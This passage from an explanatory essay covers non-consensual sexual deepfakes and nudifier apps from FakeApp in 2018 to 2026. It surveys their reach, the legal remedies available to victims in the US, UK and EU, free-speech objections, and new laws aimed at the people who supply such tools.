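*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion search for the 720 members of the European Parliament, which linked 46 women and four men to such material. That is about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Other links were search results for a member's name, where the content might have disappeared or never existed. A further 22 members had "gateway" pages, which put their photographs and biographies next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that generates a nude picture from an ordinary one.

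Gateway pages show how much the technique has changed since FakeApp, which needed hundreds of pictures. Shultz notes that a single official portrait is now enough. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis and Lakatos, 2025) estimated that nudifiers might earn up to $36 million a year. Celebrities remain targets. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reported that prosecutors found the likenesses of 1,200 people on the 12 celebrity deepfake sites they seized in September 2026.

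### Hiding the material and stopping production

The bans of 2018 made the videos harder to find on the sites most people used. This was worth doing because part of the harm comes from colleagues, relatives and strangers coming across a video. In September 2018 Google also began letting people ask it to remove fake pornography of themselves from search results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

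Even hiding the material is difficult. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google. The videos no longer opened, but a search for a politician's name still returned results linking that politician to them.

Because FakeApp ran on the user's own computer, closing a forum or deleting a clip did not stop anyone from making another. Shultz makes the same point about today's downloadable tools and argues that rules for removing images come too late, since they apply only after an image exists and somebody has found it. This objection also applies to the newer laws that require platforms to remove such material.

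Some measures have targeted the tools instead. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, became a major source of models trained to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 810 such variants of the popular image generator Stable Diffusion across the platforms it studied. Civitai users could also offer rewards for new models or images, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 deepfake requests that targeted women and 31 that targeted men. Only 23 of the requests for women were openly sexual, though people may later use a model that can reproduce a woman's face to make sexual pictures.

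Civitai eventually banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Unlike a ban on finished videos, this made new models harder to get. But people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, just as FakeApp's users kept their copies of the program when Reddit closed its forum.

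## The press and the law, 2018 to 2026

The first reports on FakeApp were about women whose faces appeared in pornography without their consent, but within weeks reporters were also writing about politics. In January 2018, an Engadget article discussed vengeful ex-partners and foreign states faking politicians' speeches in the same paragraph, and most of the rest was about fake news. It quoted Li Fan, Pinterest's head of engineering, who thought celebrity face swaps would be fairly easy to block because a site could compare each video with a database of famous faces. Gfycat tried something similar the following month. BuzzFeed's Obama video, released in April, became the best-known example of the political risk.

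Later that year, Samantha Cole, who had written the first in-depth report on u/deepfakes, wrote in Vice that the media had shifted its attention to possible political hoaxes and needed to focus on the women the videos had harmed. This emphasis affects which remedies look useful. Detection software and clear labels help against deception, but they don't help a woman whose face is in a video that its maker already calls fake.

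### The case for worrying about politics

In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) made a detailed case for taking political forgery seriously. They argued first that a fake released just before an irrevocable decision, such as an election, can do its damage before anyone debunks it. In 2017 Russian operatives leaked stolen documents, some of them altered, to hurt Emmanuel Macron's campaign for the French presidency. The attempt failed partly because Macron's team and the press had time to find the flaws. A shocking video released as the polls opened would have left them much less time.

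Their second argument is about what they call the "liar's dividend". Once people know that video can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. The dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so even a well-meant warning like BuzzFeed's increases it. Gravity_Horse, the r/deepfakes member who defended the forum, had presented the same effect as a benefit to victims of real leaks.

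Sceptics thought the alarm was overdone. Russell Brandom argued in The Verge in March 2019 that propagandists had had the software for more than a year and had barely used it, because simpler lies suited them better. Some of the evidence offered for the alarm supports his point about simpler lies. Engadget described a false story about the flu vaccine that drew more than 176,000 engagements without any video. Chesney and Citron open with an altered image of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, that appeared to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Many people believed the fakes despite their poor quality.

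Brandom was right that the predicted wave of political deepfakes had not arrived. His argument is weaker against concerns about the liar's dividend, the ability of liars to dismiss real evidence as fake, because that requires only that people know deepfakes exist.

One early case was both political and pornographic. In April 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, learned of a sex video with her face in it. People spread it on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, sometimes with rape threats or her home address. Ayyub told The Washington Post that she went to hospital with anxiety, and that police officers refused to file a report and smiled as they watched the video.

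### What a woman could do in 2018

In the United States, a woman who wanted to sue first had to find the person who made the video. Chesney and Citron note that makers could hide their identities or live abroad, that lawsuits were expensive, and that a suit could bring the video more viewers. The Post's article also described a woman in her forties whose face was put in a video at the request of a man who supplied 491 photographs of her. She wanted to take legal action, but he had deleted his posts and his account, and she could not find him.

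A woman who found the maker of a deepfake of her could consider suing for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. A private person might only have to show that the maker was negligent. A celebrity had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the maker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This should have been easy to prove against someone who had made the fake. The greater difficulty was that a maker who openly labelled a video as fake was not claiming that she had ever been filmed. Defamation therefore suited videos passed off as real, such as a supposed leak of Scarlett Johansson that had more than 1.5 million views on one porn site. A claim for "false light", which covers misleading portrayals, had the same weakness.

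Intentional infliction of emotional distress was a better fit, because it depends on "extreme and outrageous conduct" and not on whether viewers are fooled. Chesney and Citron thought making and circulating a fake sex video would probably qualify. But in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a crude magazine parody, the Supreme Court held that public figures must also prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A celebrity could therefore have trouble suing over a video labeled as fake.

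The right of publicity lets people claim compensation when someone uses their likeness for commercial gain, but most deepfake makers gave their videos away. People had a stronger claim against someone who sold the videos for $20 each, though the sums were small.

Copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman might own her selfies but probably not her publicity pictures. Even her selfies would be used only for training and would not appear in the video, so a court would have to decide whether this was fair use. The studio that owned the original film had a simpler claim, but it could choose not to bring it.

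The main claims in privacy law also fitted pornographic deepfakes badly. One covers the disclosure of private facts, but the photographs of the woman's face were often public and the naked body was someone else's. Another covers intrusion into a private place, but a maker who downloaded pictures from Instagram had not entered one.

By 2018 most states also had "revenge porn" statutes, but legislators had generally written them for real pictures of the victim's own body, shared in breach of her trust, whereas a deepfake put the victim's face on the body of a performer who had agreed to be filmed. California prosecutors had faced a similar problem in 2016, when they charged a man accused of putting his ex-wife into pornographic images. The charges were 11 counts of identity theft. The federal cyberstalking law carried up to five years in prison, but it was better suited to prosecuting people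 who used a video to torment a woman than hobbyists who never contacted her.

The website hosting a deepfake was usually easier to find than the person who made it, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protected the site. Under this law, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts had applied it even to platforms that knowingly republished illegal material. The exceptions included federal crimes and intellectual property, so copyright was the most reliable way to put legal pressure on a host, but the woman shown in the deepfake often did not own the copyright.

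Chesney and Citron proposed that platforms keep this immunity only if they took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses. To limit the risk of excessive censorship, they suggested capping damages, giving the change an expiry date and requiring victims to notify a platform before suing. Their survey of civil suits covers creators and platforms but has no section on developers who supply the software.

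Johansson told the Post that trying to protect oneself from the internet was "basically a lost cause" and that nothing could stop people from pasting her image onto another body. If a famous actress had no effective remedy, a private person was unlikely to have one. Citron, quoted in the same article, agreed that existing law was failing and wanted a broader criminal statute to provide "real deterrents". Johansson was largely right that pursuing anonymous makers was a lost cause, but her argument is weaker against laws aimed at websites and companies, which are easier to find.

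### The free-speech objection

Any new American offence had to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes. They pointed out that many altered videos are harmless or useful, and feared that officials would use a ban to prosecute people who mocked them. A ban would probably be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false.

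Their answer was to write narrow laws. The justices in *Alvarez* agreed that governments can punish some harmful lies, and fraud and defamation were already outside the First Amendment's protection. This answers the objection for deceptive videos but not for a sex video labelled as fake, which is not a lie.

A law about those videos needs a different justification, namely that the woman did not consent to the sexual use of her likeness. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois have upheld revenge porn statutes as protections of privacy. A fake reveals nothing private, since the body is not hers, and a critic could object on that ground. But the harms Ayyub and others described did not depend on the body being theirs. A rule based on consent also doesn't require officials to decide which political claims are true. The hardest cases would be sexual satires of politicians, where the woman's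 interest and the public's interest in mockery are both real.

### From Senator Sasse's bill to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 21 December 2018 Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act. It would have punished anyone who made a deepfake to distribute, or knowingly distributed one, intending to help someone commit a crime or a civil wrong. It might have covered a host that knew what it was distributing, but it could not have covered the supplier of a general tool who had no such intention. The bill offered limited protection to women in fake pornography, because it applied only to videos that looked authentic and only where another law already prohibited the harm. It expired two weeks later, when that session of Congress ended.

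One of the first state laws closed a gap in Virginia's revenge porn statute. From 1 July 2019, the statute also protected a person whose image had been used to create a picture, even if the body shown was someone else's, provided she was recognisable, for example by her face. But it punished only people who shared or sold the picture intending to coerce, harass or intimidate her. A hobbyist who posted a picture to impress other hobbyists could argue that he had no such intent.

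California's law, in force from January 2020, let the woman shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who made and disclosed it, or who knowingly shared it after someone else made it. Labelling the video as fake was no defence. A companion law on deceptive videos of election candidates exempted those that carried a clear label. The difference makes sense, because a clear label keeps voters from being deceived, but it doesn't mean that a woman agreed to appear in a sexual video. Neither state made suppliers of tools liable, and Section 230 still protected hosts.

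The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act followed on 19 May 2025. It made "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent a crime, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The offence does not cover someone who makes a deepfake but keeps it private. A fake must also be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person, so some of FakeApp's blurrier results might not have qualified.

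The more novel part of the Act was the duty it placed on hosts. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that there was no consent, according to the National Law Review. Chesney and Citron had doubted that large networks could respond to complaints even within a day or two.

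A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no liability under the Act. Since keeping a disputed picture is risky, this encourages platforms to delete too much. Feiner warned in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the law could help government censors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote to major platforms on 11 May 2026 and later that month sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It also opened a website for complaints. As of September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to victims how to use the complaint website.

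### Sharing and creating in the United Kingdom

From 31 January 2024, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate picture without consent, including one that only appears to show the person. The offence did not cover making a deepfake for private use.

Parliament closed that gap in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. The second offence covers customers like the man with the 491 photographs. The Act became law in June 2025, but the government brought these offences into force only on 6 February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the controversy over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real people.

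The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gave hosts a new duty to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and to stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

### Laws against the tools

None of the offences of making, sharing or hosting would have applied to deepfakeapp merely for releasing FakeApp. In 2026 legislators in Britain, Minnesota and the European Union turned their attention to people who supply such tools.

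Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for generating fake intimate images without taking all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The offence has applied since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. It is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier provided it for generating such images.

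People also used FakeApp for film parodies, but its developer released it in r/deepfakes, so a jury could well have found that the test was met. His view that nobody could prevent abuse would not have shown that he took reasonable steps. Finding him would still have been difficult. The Act protects a host that unknowingly stores such a tool if it acts promptly once it finds out.

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo of an identifiable person. That description fits nudifiers well, but FakeApp is a less certain case because the intimate body parts were already visible in the original video, though not in the photographs of the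 woman whose face replaced the performer's.

xAI sued, arguing that the law restricted free speech. Masnick (2026), who condemns nudifying apps, agreed that it was far too broad. A district judge refused to block it on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. That order does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

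The European Union's ban, an amendment to its AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) quotes its terms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A supplier breaks the law if its system is intended to produce intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

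Three features of the ban would make a program like FakeApp a difficult case:

- The amendment says that altering material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown. A face swap changes only the face. The best answer is that the program also *generates* a video of a woman in a sexual act, which the ban covers separately.
- The AI Act regulates systems supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free ones. An anonymous hobbyist could argue that he was not engaged in one.
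- The usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems, but Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, considers it unclear whether the ban covers someone who distributes only a model's weights. A finished program like FakeApp would be easier to bring under the ban than the components from which others could build one.

Alexandersson also reads the ban as applying to private individuals who use such tools. That is doubtful, because the original AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

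Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifying apps off their platforms.
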